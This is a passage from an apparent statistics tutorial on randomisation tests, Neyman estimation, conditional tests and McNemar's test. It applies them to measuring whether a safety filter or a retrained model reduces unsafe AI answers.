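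If the filter does nothing, a conversation run with a given seed produces the same answers in either arm, so the sharp null hypothesis holds exactly. A retrained model may have the same chance as the old one of giving an unsafe answer to each prompt, yet give different answers on any particular run. The two potential outcomes of some conversations will then differ by chance, so the sharp null hypothesis is strictly false. The test still controls its error rate if every conversation gets its own independent run. Hemerik and Goeman's version of the proof requires only that the outcomes be independent of the assignment, which holds when each conversation has the same chance of an unsafe result in both arms. The test might not control its error rate if all the conversations in one arm shared a seed, because a single unlucky seed could affect the whole arm.

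### Estimating the average effect

A p-value of 0.0053 is strong evidence that the filter changed something, but it doesn't tell the company how much. Neyman's method estimates the tested-prompt effect from the same data. As *Sharp variance estimator and causal bootstrap in stratified randomized experiments* (2024) sets out, the average effect in a stratified experiment is the average of the effects in the strata, weighted by their size. Here the sites are the strata. With $n_s$ of the $n$ conversations at site $s$, the estimate and its estimated variance are

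$$\hat\tau=\sum_s\frac{n_s}{n}\,\hat\tau_s,\qquad \widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat\tau)=\sum_s\left(\frac{n_s}{n}\right)^2\left(\frac{s_{0s}^2}{n_{0s}}+\frac{s_{1s}^2}{n_{1s}}\right),$$

where $\hat\tau_s$ is the difference between the arms at site $s$, and $s_{0s}^2$ and $s_{1s}^2$ are the variances of the observed outcomes in its control and filter arms, with $n_{0s}$ and $n_{1s}$ conversations.

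The estimate is −0.40. The clinic's control arm has variance 0.2, and dividing by five gives 0.04. The bank's control arm has variance 0.3, which gives 0.06. The other four arms have no variation, so they add nothing. Each site has a third of the conversations, so the estimated variance is (0.04 + 0.06)/9 = 0.0111, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.105. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.61 to −0.19. Switching the filter on for all 30 conversations would therefore reduce the number of unsafe ones by about 12, with a rough range from 6 to 18.

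The variance formula is conservative because it leaves out the term for how much the effect varies between conversations. Suppose the filter would make all 30 conversations safe. Its effect would then be −1 on each conversation that would otherwise go wrong and 0 on the rest, so the effects would vary exactly as much as the outcomes without the filter. With five conversations per arm at every site, including the missing term would halve the variance. Bai and colleagues show that, in large samples, an interval built without this term covers the true effect at least 95% of the time, and more often if effects vary. Leaving the term out also helps when answers are random, because it makes the variance large enough to cover the average effect over repeated runs of the same conversations, as well as the effect on the particular runs the company made.

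With only five conversations per arm, however, the interval is only a rough guide, because the estimate may not follow a bell curve and the estimated variances may be far from the true ones. For example, the formula treats the council's effect as zero with no uncertainty. But if two of the council's ten conversations would have been unsafe without the filter, there is a 22% chance that the draw would put both in the filter arm, where a working filter would make them safe and its effect would not show in the data.

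The two methods also give different measures of how strong the evidence is. The estimate is 3.79 standard errors below zero, which on a normal curve gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00007, about seventy times smaller than the exact 0.0053. Neyman's standard error uses the variation within each arm, and the filter arm has none. The randomisation test assumes that the six unsafe conversations could have landed in either arm, which gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.141 instead of Neyman's 0.105.

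On the same data, Neyman's test can reject the hypothesis that a filter has no average effect while Fisher's test does not reject the hypothesis that it has no effect at all. These results conflict, because a filter with a non-zero average effect must have changed something. They can occur together because Neyman's test is more powerful when the effect is constant and non-zero. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) shows that such disagreements are common.

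There are also confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage at any sample size, but they have tended to be wider than intervals based on the normal approximation, especially when one arm is small. Sandoval, Balakrishnan and colleagues construct some that close this gap in effective sample size in *On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026).

### No effect on anyone, or no effect on average

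The company may well expect a filter to help with some conversations and make others worse, for instance by replacing a useful warning with a vague refusal. It then cares about the *average null hypothesis*, that the effects on individual conversations average zero. This hypothesis doesn't determine the missing outcomes, so there is more than one way to fill them in at step 2. If the company fills them in as though the filter had no effect on any conversation, the p-value may be wrong.

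*On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) gives a small example, reversed here so that lower scores are better. Reviewers score each of six conversations 0, ½ or 1 for harm.

| Conversations | Harm without filter | Harm with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | ½ |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | ½ |

The average is ⅔ in both columns, so the filter has no average effect. If the draw gives the filter to conversations 5 and 6 and to either 3 or 4, every filtered conversation scores ½ and every unfiltered one scores 1. No other split of those six scores is as favourable to the filter, so the p-value is 1/20 and the company rejects at the 5% level. Two of the 20 possible draws lead to this result, so the true error rate is 10%.

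When outcomes are simply safe or unsafe, the test also controls the error rate for the average null hypothesis. Sudijono and colleagues proved this in November 2026, at any sample size, for three designs: a single group split at random into equal arms, matched pairs, and a fair coin flip for each unit (with a suitably centred statistic). This works because a conversation that the filter makes safe counts in the filter's favour whichever arm it is assigned to, either as a safe filtered conversation or as an unsafe unfiltered one. The randomisation test treats that conversation's outcome as fixed, so in the reference set it counts for the filter in some assignments and against it in others. The statistic therefore varies more across the reference set than it would across repeats of the real experiment, which makes the test conservative.

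The clinic's ten conversations are a single group with equal arms, so its p-value of 0.024 is also valid evidence that the filter lowered the average unsafe rate on those ten. For a single group with unequal arms, Sudijono and colleagues show that doubling the one-sided p-value is enough to make it valid. The three-site test is not one of the proven designs, because it has several sites with more than two conversations each. For stratified experiments of this kind, they mention exact methods by Li, Spertus and Stark.

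In larger experiments with graded outcomes, the main danger is that the arms differ in both size and variance. Suppose 100 conversations get the filter and 900 do not, and the filter leaves the average harm score unchanged but raises the variance of the scores from 1 to 4. Over repeated draws, the variance of the difference in averages is roughly 4/100 + 1/900, or 0.041. In the reference set it is about 4/900 + 1/100, or 0.014, because the redrawing mixes the two arms' scores and in effect divides each variance by the wrong arm's size. A two-sided test at the 5% level would then reject about 24% of the time, and a bigger experiment with the same proportions would not lower that rate.

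The remedy is to divide the difference by its standard error and use the result, called a *studentised* statistic, in the test. The difference and its standard error are both recalculated for every assignment in the reference set. In large samples, the reference distribution approaches the standard normal distribution, and the statistic's actual distribution under the average null hypothesis has the same spread or a smaller one. Wu and Ding prove that the studentised test keeps its exact error rate under the sharp null hypothesis and controls the error rate under the average null hypothesis in large samples. For stratified experiments, their proof covers a few large strata, and they conjecture that the result also holds for many small ones.

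In the three-site example, studentising leaves the p-value at 0.0053 because the observed assignment is still the most extreme. But large-sample guarantees provide little assurance with five conversations per arm. In Wu and Ding's simulations, which had three or four arms, five units per arm was "far from the asymptotic regime", while the results with twenty were much closer to what the theory predicts.

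### From a test to an interval

A randomisation test can also give an interval for the effect without assuming a bell curve. So far the company has tested an effect of zero, but it can test any other constant effect in the same way. Suppose reviewers also score the clinic's ten conversations for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The unfiltered conversations score 62, 70, 75, 81 and 92, and the filtered ones score 41, 50, 54, 59 and 71. The filtered average minus the unfiltered average is −21.

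To test whether the filter lowers every score by exactly 10, the company adds 10 to each filtered score and runs the usual test on all ten scores. If the hypothesis is right, these are the scores the conversations would have received without the filter, so the random assignment did not affect them. Of the 252 possible assignments, 22 give the filter arm an average at least as low as the actual assignment does, so the p-value is 0.087 and a reduction of 10 is compatible with the data. The same test on the original scores rules out an effect of zero, because only three assignments give an average that low, for a p-value of 0.012.

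Repeating this for every possible effect, and keeping those for which both one-sided p-values are above 0.025, gives a 95% interval from −38 to −3.5. Neyman's method gives −35 to −7 for the same scores. The randomisation interval is wider because it doesn't use a normal approximation, which makes intervals too narrow with five conversations per arm. However, it assumes that the effect is the same for every conversation, which is doubtful for a filter that rewrites only the dangerous answers. Wu and Ding show that inverting the studentised test removes this assumption, but the resulting interval, like Neyman's, is valid only in large samples.

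When outcomes are either safe or unsafe, a constant effect makes little sense, since it could only be −1, 0 or 1. The company can instead test how many of the 15 filtered conversations the filter made safe. If it made one safe, then seven of the 30 conversations would have been unsafe without the filter, and the draw put only one of those seven in the filter arm. The probability of one or fewer landing there is 0.025 if the extra conversation was at the clinic, 0.032 if it was at the bank and 0.038 if it was at the council. All three are below 0.05, so the company can reject one as well as none. It can't reject two, because the corresponding probability would be 0.11 if both were at the council. The company can conclude with 95% confidence that the filter made at least two of the 15 conversations safe.

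## Conditioning on ancillary statistics

Random assignment can still give one arm more of the hard prompts. Suppose the company tests its filter on six hard and six easy prompts, and a random number generator picks six of the 12 for the filter without regard to difficulty. The filter arm happens to get two hard prompts and the control arm gets four. In both arms, every hard prompt leads to an unsafe answer and every easy one to a safe answer. The filter has no effect, yet two of six answers are unsafe with it and four of six are unsafe without it.

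The ordinary randomisation test compares this result with all 924 ways of choosing six prompts out of 12. One of these assignments gives the filter arm no hard prompts, 36 give it one and 225 give it two, so the one-sided p-value is 262/924, or 0.28. If the company compares the result only with the 225 assignments that give the filter arm two hard prompts, the p-value is 1. The mix of prompts explains the whole gap between the arms, so all 225 assignments show the same difference.

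A p-value of 0.28 would not have misled anyone, but a more lopsided draw could. The ordinary p-value is 37/924, or 0.04, if the filter arm has one hard prompt, and 0.001 if it has none. The ordinary test is therefore significant at the 5% level in 37 of the 924 possible draws, an error rate of 4%, which is within the 5% limit. But all 37 of those results are false positives, and the company can tell that it has one of those draws by looking at the prompts.

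### Relevant subsets and the two instruments

Fisher argued in 1956 that we should compare a result with a *relevant subset* of possible results that resemble it, rather than automatically with everything the experiment could have produced. Hennessy, Dasgupta and colleagues admit in *A conditional randomization test to account for covariate imbalance in randomized experiments* (2017) that "similar to the observed set" is vague, and that it isn't obvious why a smaller set should lead to better inferences.

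The best-known argument for conditioning on an ancillary statistic comes from *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) and is usually retold with two measuring instruments. A laboratory flips a fair coin to decide which instrument will measure an unknown quantity $\theta$. Both have normally distributed errors, but the first instrument's standard deviation $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the second's, $\sigma_2$. The laboratory knows which instrument it used and wants to test $\theta=0$ at the 5% level against the alternative that $\theta$ is about $\sigma_1$.

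Rejecting when the measurement exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of the instrument used gives a 5% error rate with either instrument. A more powerful rule with the same overall error rate is, approximately, to reject above $1.28\sigma_1$ with the coarse instrument and above $5\sigma_2$ with the precise one. The precise instrument then almost never produces a false alarm, so the coarse one can have an error rate of nearly 10%. If $\theta=\sigma_1$, the test with the coarse instrument rejects 39% of the time under this rule and 26% under the first, while the test with the precise instrument practically always rejects under both.

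Cox accepted the second rule for someone who cares only about long-run performance, but thought it unsuitable for finding out "what we can learn from the data that we have". A laboratory that used the coarse instrument would report a result at the 5% level even though its error rate was 10%, because the coin could have selected the other instrument.

The choice of instrument is an *ancillary statistic*. Each instrument has probability 1/2 whatever $\theta$ is, so the choice alone carries no information about $\theta$, but it determines how precise the measurement is. According to the *conditionality principle*, we should calculate probabilities given the observed value of the ancillary statistic. In the company's test, the number of hard prompts in the filter arm is ancillary, because the random number generator determines its distribution and the filter doesn't affect it.

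Fisher also used conditioning on ancillary statistics to try to derive probabilities for unknown quantities without a prior distribution. Zabell (1992) recounts that this argument rested on an intuition that Buehler and Feddersen proved false in 1963. Conditional randomisation tests don't depend on that intuition, because their validity has a separate proof.

### The conditional randomisation test

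Hennessy and colleagues credit Cox with introducing the test in 1982. The company first sorts every assignment its design allows into exactly one group. Here there are seven groups, one for each possible number of hard prompts in the filter arm, from zero to six. After the draw, the company runs the usual randomisation test, using only the group that contains the observed assignment as the reference set.

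Within a group $G_k$ all assignments are still equally likely, so the proof in the previous section applies to each group separately. If the filter changes nothing, then

$$P(p\le\alpha)=\sum_k P(p\le\alpha\mid G_k)\,P(G_k)\le\sum_k\alpha\,P(G_k)=\alpha.$$

The conditional test keeps the error rate at or below $\alpha$ both overall and among draws like the one the company got, while the ordinary test guarantees only the overall rate.

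Conditioning can also make it easier to detect a filter that works. Suppose the filter makes the answer to every hard prompt safe, so the only unsafe answers are to hard prompts in the control arm.

| Hard prompts in filter arm | Share of draws | Ordinary p-value | Conditional p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.008 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 24.4% | 0.030 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 43.3% | 0.091 | 0.050 |
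| 4 | 24.4% | 0.227 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

At the 5% level, the ordinary test detects this filter in 28% of draws and the conditional test in 43%. The ordinary test detects it only when the filter arm got fewer than its share of hard prompts, and in those draws even a useless filter would look better than it is. The conditional test detects the filter when the arms are balanced, which makes the comparison fair.

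Hennessy and colleagues studied the same trade-off in simulations with 100 units, 50 in each arm, divided into two equal strata. Outcomes within a stratum had a standard deviation of 1, and the strata differed on average by $\lambda$, which was 0, 1.5 or 3. The treatment raised every outcome by the same amount, which varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and they drew 1,000 random assignments for each setting. When the strata didn't differ, the ordinary and conditional tests performed almost identically. As $\lambda$ increased, only the ordinary test lost power. For $\lambda=3$ and an effect of 0.5, a normal approximation gives a power of about 28% for the ordinary test and 70% for the conditional one.

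They also measured each test's false-alarm rate with the imbalance held fixed. The ordinary test's rate was below 5% when the treatment arm had 25 units from each stratum, and above 5% when it had 30 from one and 20 from the other. Under the normal approximation with $\lambda=3$, these rates are practically zero and about 30%. Imbalances this large are not rare, since about one draw in 14 is at least as uneven. The conditional test's rate stayed at 5% throughout.

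Changing the test statistic achieves much the same as conditioning. In the same simulations, an ordinary test that averaged the differences within the two strata matched the conditional test's power. Its false-alarm rate rose above 5% when the split was 40 to 10, but a fair draw would almost never be that uneven. Averaging within strata also corrects the estimate. In the 12-prompt example with the useless filter, the raw difference is −0.33, but the difference is zero among both the hard prompts and the easy ones. The Royal Statistical Society's *Randomisation in Clinical Trials* notes that an estimate that is unbiased given the features of the units is also unbiased overall.

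### Conditioning on sites

The company can use the same method if it randomised units without regard to site. Zheng and Zelen (2008) developed the method in *Multi-center clinical trials* for trials at many hospitals. These trials usually assign patients in blocks in order of arrival, regardless of hospital, which leaves the number of patients in each arm at each hospital to chance. Zheng and Zelen condition on those numbers. For the 2026 trial of AI Consult, a conditional test would use only assignments that put as many officers in each arm at each clinic as the actual assignment did.

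Redrawing assignments that respect both the blocks and the hospital totals is difficult, so Zheng and Zelen use a normal approximation. Let $S$ be the total of the outcomes in the treatment arm and $\mathbf{n}$ the list of treated patients per hospital. Conditioning reduces the variance of $S$ to

$$\operatorname{Var}(S\mid\mathbf{n})=\operatorname{Var}(S)-\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{-1}\mathbf{c},$$

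where $\mathbf{c}$ holds the covariances of $S$ with the entries of $\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ is the covariance matrix of $\mathbf{n}$ (with a generalised inverse, since the entries add up to a fixed total). The more the hospitals differ in their outcomes, the more variance this removes.

Their simulations show when that is worth doing. The success rates were 50% and 70% in the two arms, hospitals differed greatly, and patients were randomised in blocks of four. With 240 patients at 20 hospitals, the conditional test had a power of 64%, against 48% for a randomisation test that ignored hospitals. With 240 patients at 80 hospitals, the conditional test did slightly worse, at 46% against 49%. A hospital contributes nothing to a within-hospital comparison if all its patients are in the same arm, which happens often when hospitals average three patients each. An organisation with three large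 sites should therefore condition on site, but one with hundreds of customers who each supply two or three prompts may lose power by conditioning on customer.

### Features measured on a scale

Difficulty may be a score instead of a label, and then few assignments or none will match the observed balance exactly. Branson and Miratrix (2018), in *Randomization Tests that Condition on Non-Categorical Covariate Balance*, accept assignments whose balance is close enough. They measure imbalance by the Mahalanobis distance

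$$M=\frac{n_1n_0}{n}(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_0)^{\top}\mathbf{C}^{-1}(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_0),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_0$ are the average features in the two arms and $\mathbf{C}$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The test draws new assignments at random and keeps those with a similar $M$ in which each feature leans towards the same arm as in the real draw.

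Branson and Miratrix simulated 100 units, 50 per arm, with four features of increasing importance. When the features predicted the outcome, the conditional test was more powerful than the ordinary one, especially when it kept only 10% of assignments and matched the balance of each feature separately. An ordinary test with a regression-adjusted statistic was the most powerful, but the conditional test came close when the conditioning was stricter.

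They then sorted 10,000 assignments of an ineffective treatment into ten groups, from best to worst balanced. The ordinary test gave too few false positives in the balanced groups and clearly too many in the unbalanced ones, while the conditional and regression-adjusted tests kept the false positive rate near 5% in all ten. Dividing each feature into categories worked less well. With two categories per feature, an average of four units out of 100 had no counterpart in the other arm and were dropped from the test. That average rose to 54 with three categories and 88 with four.

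### Fisher's exact test and its margins

The result of the 12-prompt test with the useless filter fits in a two-by-two table.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Control | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The totals are the table's *margins*. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes Fisher's exact test as conditional on both the row and the column margins, and statisticians have argued for decades about whether this conditioning is justified. The company's test needs no such justification because both margins are already fixed. The row totals are fixed because the generator had to pick six prompts for the filter. The column totals are fixed because, under the sharp null hypothesis, the same six prompts give unsafe answers whichever prompts the generator picks. If the company had flipped a coin for each prompt instead, the row totals would have been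 random but ancillary, and Fisher's test would be a conditional randomisation test.

The argument is about a different model, in which each answer in an arm is independently unsafe with the same probability. The total number of unsafe answers then varies and is only approximately ancillary. Suppose each arm has six answers. If both arms have an unsafe rate of one half, the total has a mean of six and a standard deviation of 1.7. If one arm's rate is zero and the other's is one, the total is always six. The total therefore contains a little information about the difference between the rates, and conditioning on it discards that information.

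The disagreement can be large in small tables. Suppose each arm has three prompts, and all the control answers are unsafe while all the filtered answers are safe. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. In 1947 George Barnard proposed a test that doesn't fix the total number of unsafe answers. If every answer has the same probability $\pi$ of being unsafe, this result has probability $\pi^3(1-\pi)^3$, which is at most 1/64, or 0.016. Critics of Fisher's test say that it wastes evidence and that its few possible p-values make it too cautious. Its defenders reply that the total contains almost no information about the difference between the arms, so once we know that three answers were unsafe, experiments with none or six unsafe answers are irrelevant, like the instrument the laboratory didn't use.

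Barnard later abandoned his test. *What is a randomization test?* argues that much of the controversy comes from confusing tests based on actual randomisation with tests based on a model, and that a test which lets the column totals vary cannot test the sharp null hypothesis. Barnard's test is unsuitable for the company because prompts differ in difficulty. If three of the six prompts always fail and the other three never do, a useless filter gets the perfect result in one draw out of 20. Fisher's test gives exactly this probability, whereas Barnard's gives 1/64, about a third of it.

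### Basu's objection

Taken in full, the conditionality principle would make randomisation tests useless. Every feature of a random assignment is ancillary, because the design determines its distribution. The company could therefore condition on the balance of difficulty, then on language, length and topic, until only the actual assignment was left in the reference set. The p-value would then always be 1. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) observes that the principle would also make us disregard deliberate randomisation in medical trials, and treats this as a serious failure of the principle.

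The statistician Debabrata Basu drew the opposite conclusion in 1980, in a paper reprinted as Basu (2011), *Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data*. *Basu on Randomization Tests* (2011) describes the paper as a critique of using randomisation as the source of probability in an analysis. Suppose two companies have the same 12 prompts in the same arms, with no unsafe answers in the filter arm and four in the control arm. The first company drew its assignment from all 924 ways of splitting the prompts evenly between the arms. The second wrote two lists of six prompts and flipped one coin to decide which list got the filter. The ordinary p-value is 0.030 for the first company and 0.5 for the second. A critic asks why identical answers to identical prompts should count as such different evidence merely because of assignments that were never drawn.

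One reply is that the draws offer different protection. Whoever wrote the second company's lists may have put the four riskiest prompts on the same list, knowingly or not, in which case a useless filter would do this well half the time. The critic can answer that an analyst should examine the prompts and allow for their difficulty, but this works only for differences that somebody has noticed. *What is a randomization test?* makes this point about units that look comparable today but may later turn out to differ in a way that was overlooked.

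Experimenters can stratify on what they know and randomise the rest. This answers a related objection, set out by Senn (2014) in *Fisher's game with the devil*, that Nature isn't a malevolent opponent, so experimenters would do better to use what they know than to leave the assignment to chance.

Rubin (1980) replied to Basu in the same journal issue, in *Comment on Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data*, and conceded part of Basu's argument. In a passage that Hennessy and colleagues quote, Rubin says that complicated questions, such as how to adjust for features noticed after the experiment, require more flexible tools than Fisher's test. Conditional tests are one such tool. They discard some undrawn assignments as irrelevant, consistent with Basu's point, but keep enough for a test.

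No theorem determines how far to condition. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) finds no version of the conditionality principle that specifies which ancillary statistic to use in every problem. Evans and Frangakis (2022), in *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence*, propose using only ancillary statistics whose own distribution doesn't affect whether other statistics are ancillary. In practice the choice is a judgement about which features predict unsafe answers. This choice matters most in very small experiments, and Cox (2009), in *Randomization in the Design of Experiments*, uses conditionality to explain why randomisation has only a limited role when there are very few units.

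### Is the prompt set itself ancillary?

So far we have treated the list of prompts as fixed and only the assignment as random. We could also treat the list as the outcome of an earlier process, in which users complained, staff filed reports and an engineer picked some of them. Whether the company may condition on the list depends on which effect it wants to know.

When estimating the effect on the tested prompts, the analysis may treat the prompt list as fixed, provided that nobody chose the prompts based on the assignment or the outcomes in this test. The randomisation test works for any list that was final before the random assignment was drawn. Prompts from incident reports qualify even though people filed the reports because of earlier bad answers, since those answers came before the draw. This reasoning does not cover removing prompts after seeing the test results, which a later section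 discusses.

The target effect is different because it depends on how common each kind of prompt is. If $q_d$ is the share of prompts of difficulty $d$ in the traffic the company cares about, and $\tau_d$ is the average effect on them, then

$$\tau_{\text{target}}=\sum_d q_d\,\tau_d.$$

The tested-prompt effect has the same form, with the shares in the test set in place of $q_d$ and the average effects on the tested prompts in place of $\tau_d$.

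Statisticians who fit regressions routinely treat the explanatory variables as fixed. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* traces this habit to an extended form of the conditionality principle, which applies when the unknowns divide into the distribution of the explanatory variables and their relation to the outcome, and only the relation is of interest. For the target effect, the distribution of prompts is also of interest, so the extended principle doesn't apply and the analysis has to account for how the prompts were selected. Zheng and Zelen similarly call the patients in a trial a "collection" rather than a sample, and say that any wider conclusion depends on how well the collection approximates a defined population.

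### Working rules

The company should fix the conditioning variables, the grouping and the test statistic before the draw. If it tried several groupings after seeing the outcomes and reported the smallest p-value, the 5% guarantee would no longer hold. The test statistic must also be fixed in advance because the choice can change the p-value even after conditioning. Hennessy and colleagues originally claimed that the plain difference and the average of within-stratum differences always give the same conditional p-value, but withdrew the claim after Peng Ding found an error. They give a counterexample with five units in which the two p-values are 1 and 0.67.

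Fixing the grouping in advance also ensures that the groups don't overlap. Branson and Miratrix prove that their test is valid when they divide the imbalance scale into bins beforehand. They have no such proof for the version that centres a window on the observed imbalance, where the groups can overlap, although it held its error rate in their simulations. A method from genetics, whose groups also overlap, uses only assignments that move exactly half of the treated units to the other arm. *What is a randomization test?* cites numerical examples in which this method produces too many false positives.

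Only features settled before the assignment are suitable. The company may record them later, provided the intervention cannot affect them. In the marketing experiment that Hennessy and colleagues analysed, for example, customers gave their age and income in the same survey in which they rated the product. Suppose instead that reviewers label prompts as hard or easy after reading the answers, and call a prompt hard whenever its answer is unsafe. In the balanced draw with the perfect filter, they would label three prompts hard, all in the control arm. Every assignment that puts those three prompts in the control arm gives the same difference, so the p-value would be 1 even though the filter worked every time. Reviewers should rate difficulty from the prompt alone.

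The reference set must also contain at least 20 equally likely assignments for a p-value of 0.05 to be possible. If the company sorted its 12 prompts into six difficulty levels of two, and the draw split only four of the pairs between the arms, only $2^4=16$ assignments would remain. Having more than 20 assignments may still not be enough. When the filter arm has two hard prompts, the reference set contains 225 assignments, but swapping easy prompts that are all safe does not change the test statistic, so the smallest possible p-value with the perfect filter is 1/15.

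A few broad categories are therefore usually better than many narrow ones. The marketing experiment had 2,256 customers and eight features with 79,200 possible combinations, which Hennessy and colleagues reduced to seven clusters without using the outcomes or the assignment. Conditioning on the clusters lowered the p-value for the two best-liked products from 0.06 to 0.04. They call this gain marginal, and it was probably small because the features didn't predict preferences very well.

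If the company knows beforehand how difficult each prompt is, it can avoid most of this by drawing three hard and three easy prompts for each arm. All 400 possible assignments are then balanced, and the perfect filter gets a p-value of 0.05 on every draw.

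## Comparing two model versions on the same fixed prompts

In offline tests of a retrained model, the company can run both the old and the new version on every prompt, so it seldom divides the prompts between two arms. Both versions are then tested on the same mix of hard and easy prompts. But the proof that the randomisation test is valid relies on assigning prompts to versions at random, and this design has no random assignment.

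Suppose the company runs each version once on 40 prompts from its incident reports, and reviewers mark all 80 answers.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 24 | 1 |
| **Old version unsafe** | 8 | 7 |

The old version gave 15 unsafe answers to the 40 prompts and the new one gave 8, so the difference in the unsafe rate is −7/40, or −0.175. The versions agree on 31 prompts, so the difference comes from the other nine, of which eight favour the new version. *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the null hypothesis that each of these nine prompts was equally likely to favour either version, like tosses of a fair coin. There would then be $2^9=512$ equally likely patterns. Ten of them favour the new version on at least eight prompts and another ten favour the old version on at least eight, so the two-sided p-value is 20/512,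 or 0.039.

The *paired sign-flip test* does the same for graded scores. Let $d_i$ be the new version's score minus the old version's on prompt $i$. The company recalculates the average difference with every combination of plus and minus signs on the $d_i$. The two-sided p-value is the share of combinations that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. When each outcome is either safe or unsafe, this is the exact form of McNemar's test.

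Software often replaces the exact count with a chi-squared approximation, which here gives a p-value of 0.020, about half the correct value. The approximation can matter in large tests too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models whose scores differ by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark. The approximate p-value is 0.049 and the exact one is 0.054.

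### A test borrowed from randomised experiments

Researchers who compare search engines faced this problem long before language models. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, compared two systems on the same 50 search topics. System A scored 0.258 on average and system B 0.206, on a scale that rewards ranking relevant documents near the top. To justify a sign-flip test, they imagined that a single system N had produced both results for every topic, with "A" and "B" as arbitrary labels. There are $2^{50}$ ways to assign the labels, so they sampled 100,000 at random. Of these, 1,380 gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.0138.

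On the same scores, a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.0153. A *bootstrap*, which redraws topics with replacement from the 50, gives 0.0107. The three methods largely agreed across 18,820 pairs of systems, and Smucker and colleagues recommended the randomisation test because it doesn't assume that the topics are a random sample. They advised against the sign test, which gives 0.32 here because it counts the 29 topics A won but ignores the margins. That objection doesn't apply to the company's test, because every difference between a safe and an unsafe answer is the same size.

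The explanation based on system N is incomplete, however. On one topic A scored 0.499 and B scored 0.577. A search engine that returns the same ranking every time could not have produced both scores, so this one topic would already prove that the systems differ. Any uncertainty about which is better must have another source. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) attributes the noise in such evaluations mainly to the sampling of topics, but this brings back the random-sampling assumption that the randomisation test was supposed to avoid.

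In *What is a randomization test?*, Zhang and Zhao give the two situations different names. They call a test a *randomisation test* if its probabilities come from a randomisation that somebody carried out, and a *quasi-randomisation test* if they don't, even if the arithmetic is identical. In their example, an experimenter pairs units and flips a coin within each pair to decide which unit gets which treatment. An observer finds units that already have one treatment or the other and pairs those that look alike. Both can flip the signs of the within-pair differences and get the same p-value, but the observer also has to assume that the members of each pair are interchangeable apart from the treatment.

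They show how much this can matter with a trial in six wards of a hospital near Melbourne. The wards lost their weekend allied health services one by one, a month apart, in random order, and the outcome was the logarithm of each patient's length of stay. Only the order was random, so the randomisation test uses the 720 possible orders. Its 90% interval for the effect runs from −0.09 to 0.72 without adjustment and from 0.06 to 0.30 after adjusting for ward. Shuffling patients between wards instead gives 0.30 to 0.42 without adjustment and 0.04 to 0.19 after adjusting for ward. These two intervals are narrower but don't overlap. Nobody had randomised patients to wards, and the wards had different specialities.

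By this definition, the company's p-value of 0.039 comes from a quasi-randomisation test, so its validity depends on the company's reason for treating the labels "old" and "new" as interchangeable.

### What can supply the probability

Language models offer a reason that deterministic search engines lack. Their answers vary from run to run, because a model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones. Suppose that on prompt $i$ both versions give response $r$ with probability $f_i(r)$, and that the two runs are independent. Then

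$$P(\text{old gives }r,\ \text{new gives }s)=f_i(r)f_i(s)=P(\text{old gives }s,\ \text{new gives }r).$$

Swapping the labels leaves the probability unchanged. If runs on different prompts are also independent, all 512 sign patterns for the nine differing prompts are equally likely, and the test is exact. The function $f_i$ can differ for every prompt, so it doesn't matter how the company chose its 40 prompts, as long as it ran both versions afresh. The probability comes from the models' random sampling of outputs, which actually took place.

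The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same response distribution on every prompt. Retraining nearly always changes some distribution a little, so the company will care more about the average probability of an unsafe answer. Let the probability of an unsafe answer to prompt $i$ be $a_i$ for the old version and $b_i$ for the new one. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ differ on some prompts but have the same average across prompts, the total difference still has mean zero. The sign-flip test then overstates the variance of that total by $\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2$ on average, so with many prompts the test is conservative.

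When both versions are deterministic, their responses don't vary by chance. The new version gives seven fewer unsafe answers on these 40 prompts, and rerunning the test would give the same difference. A p-value of 0.039 can then refer only to an imagined random draw of prompts from a population in which the prompts on which the versions differ favour each version equally often. Kotawala explicitly treats the prompts as a random sample, and says that otherwise the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity that needs no test. This is right for deterministic outputs. With sampled outputs, the gap between the two versions' unsafe probabilities is also fixed, but it can't be determined from one run of each.

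Fixing a sampled model's seed lets the company repeat its test exactly, but it doesn't make the model deterministic for users. Another seed would have produced other answers, and users won't all get the seed from the test.

### Run order and grading

The argument for interchangeable labels fails if anything besides the version differs between the two runs. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on getting software services running, and some of its checks on reference solutions failed on a busy machine but passed on an idle one. If the company runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, when the machine is less busy, it may mistake an effect of machine load for an effect of retraining. The provider may also change how it serves the model between the two runs.

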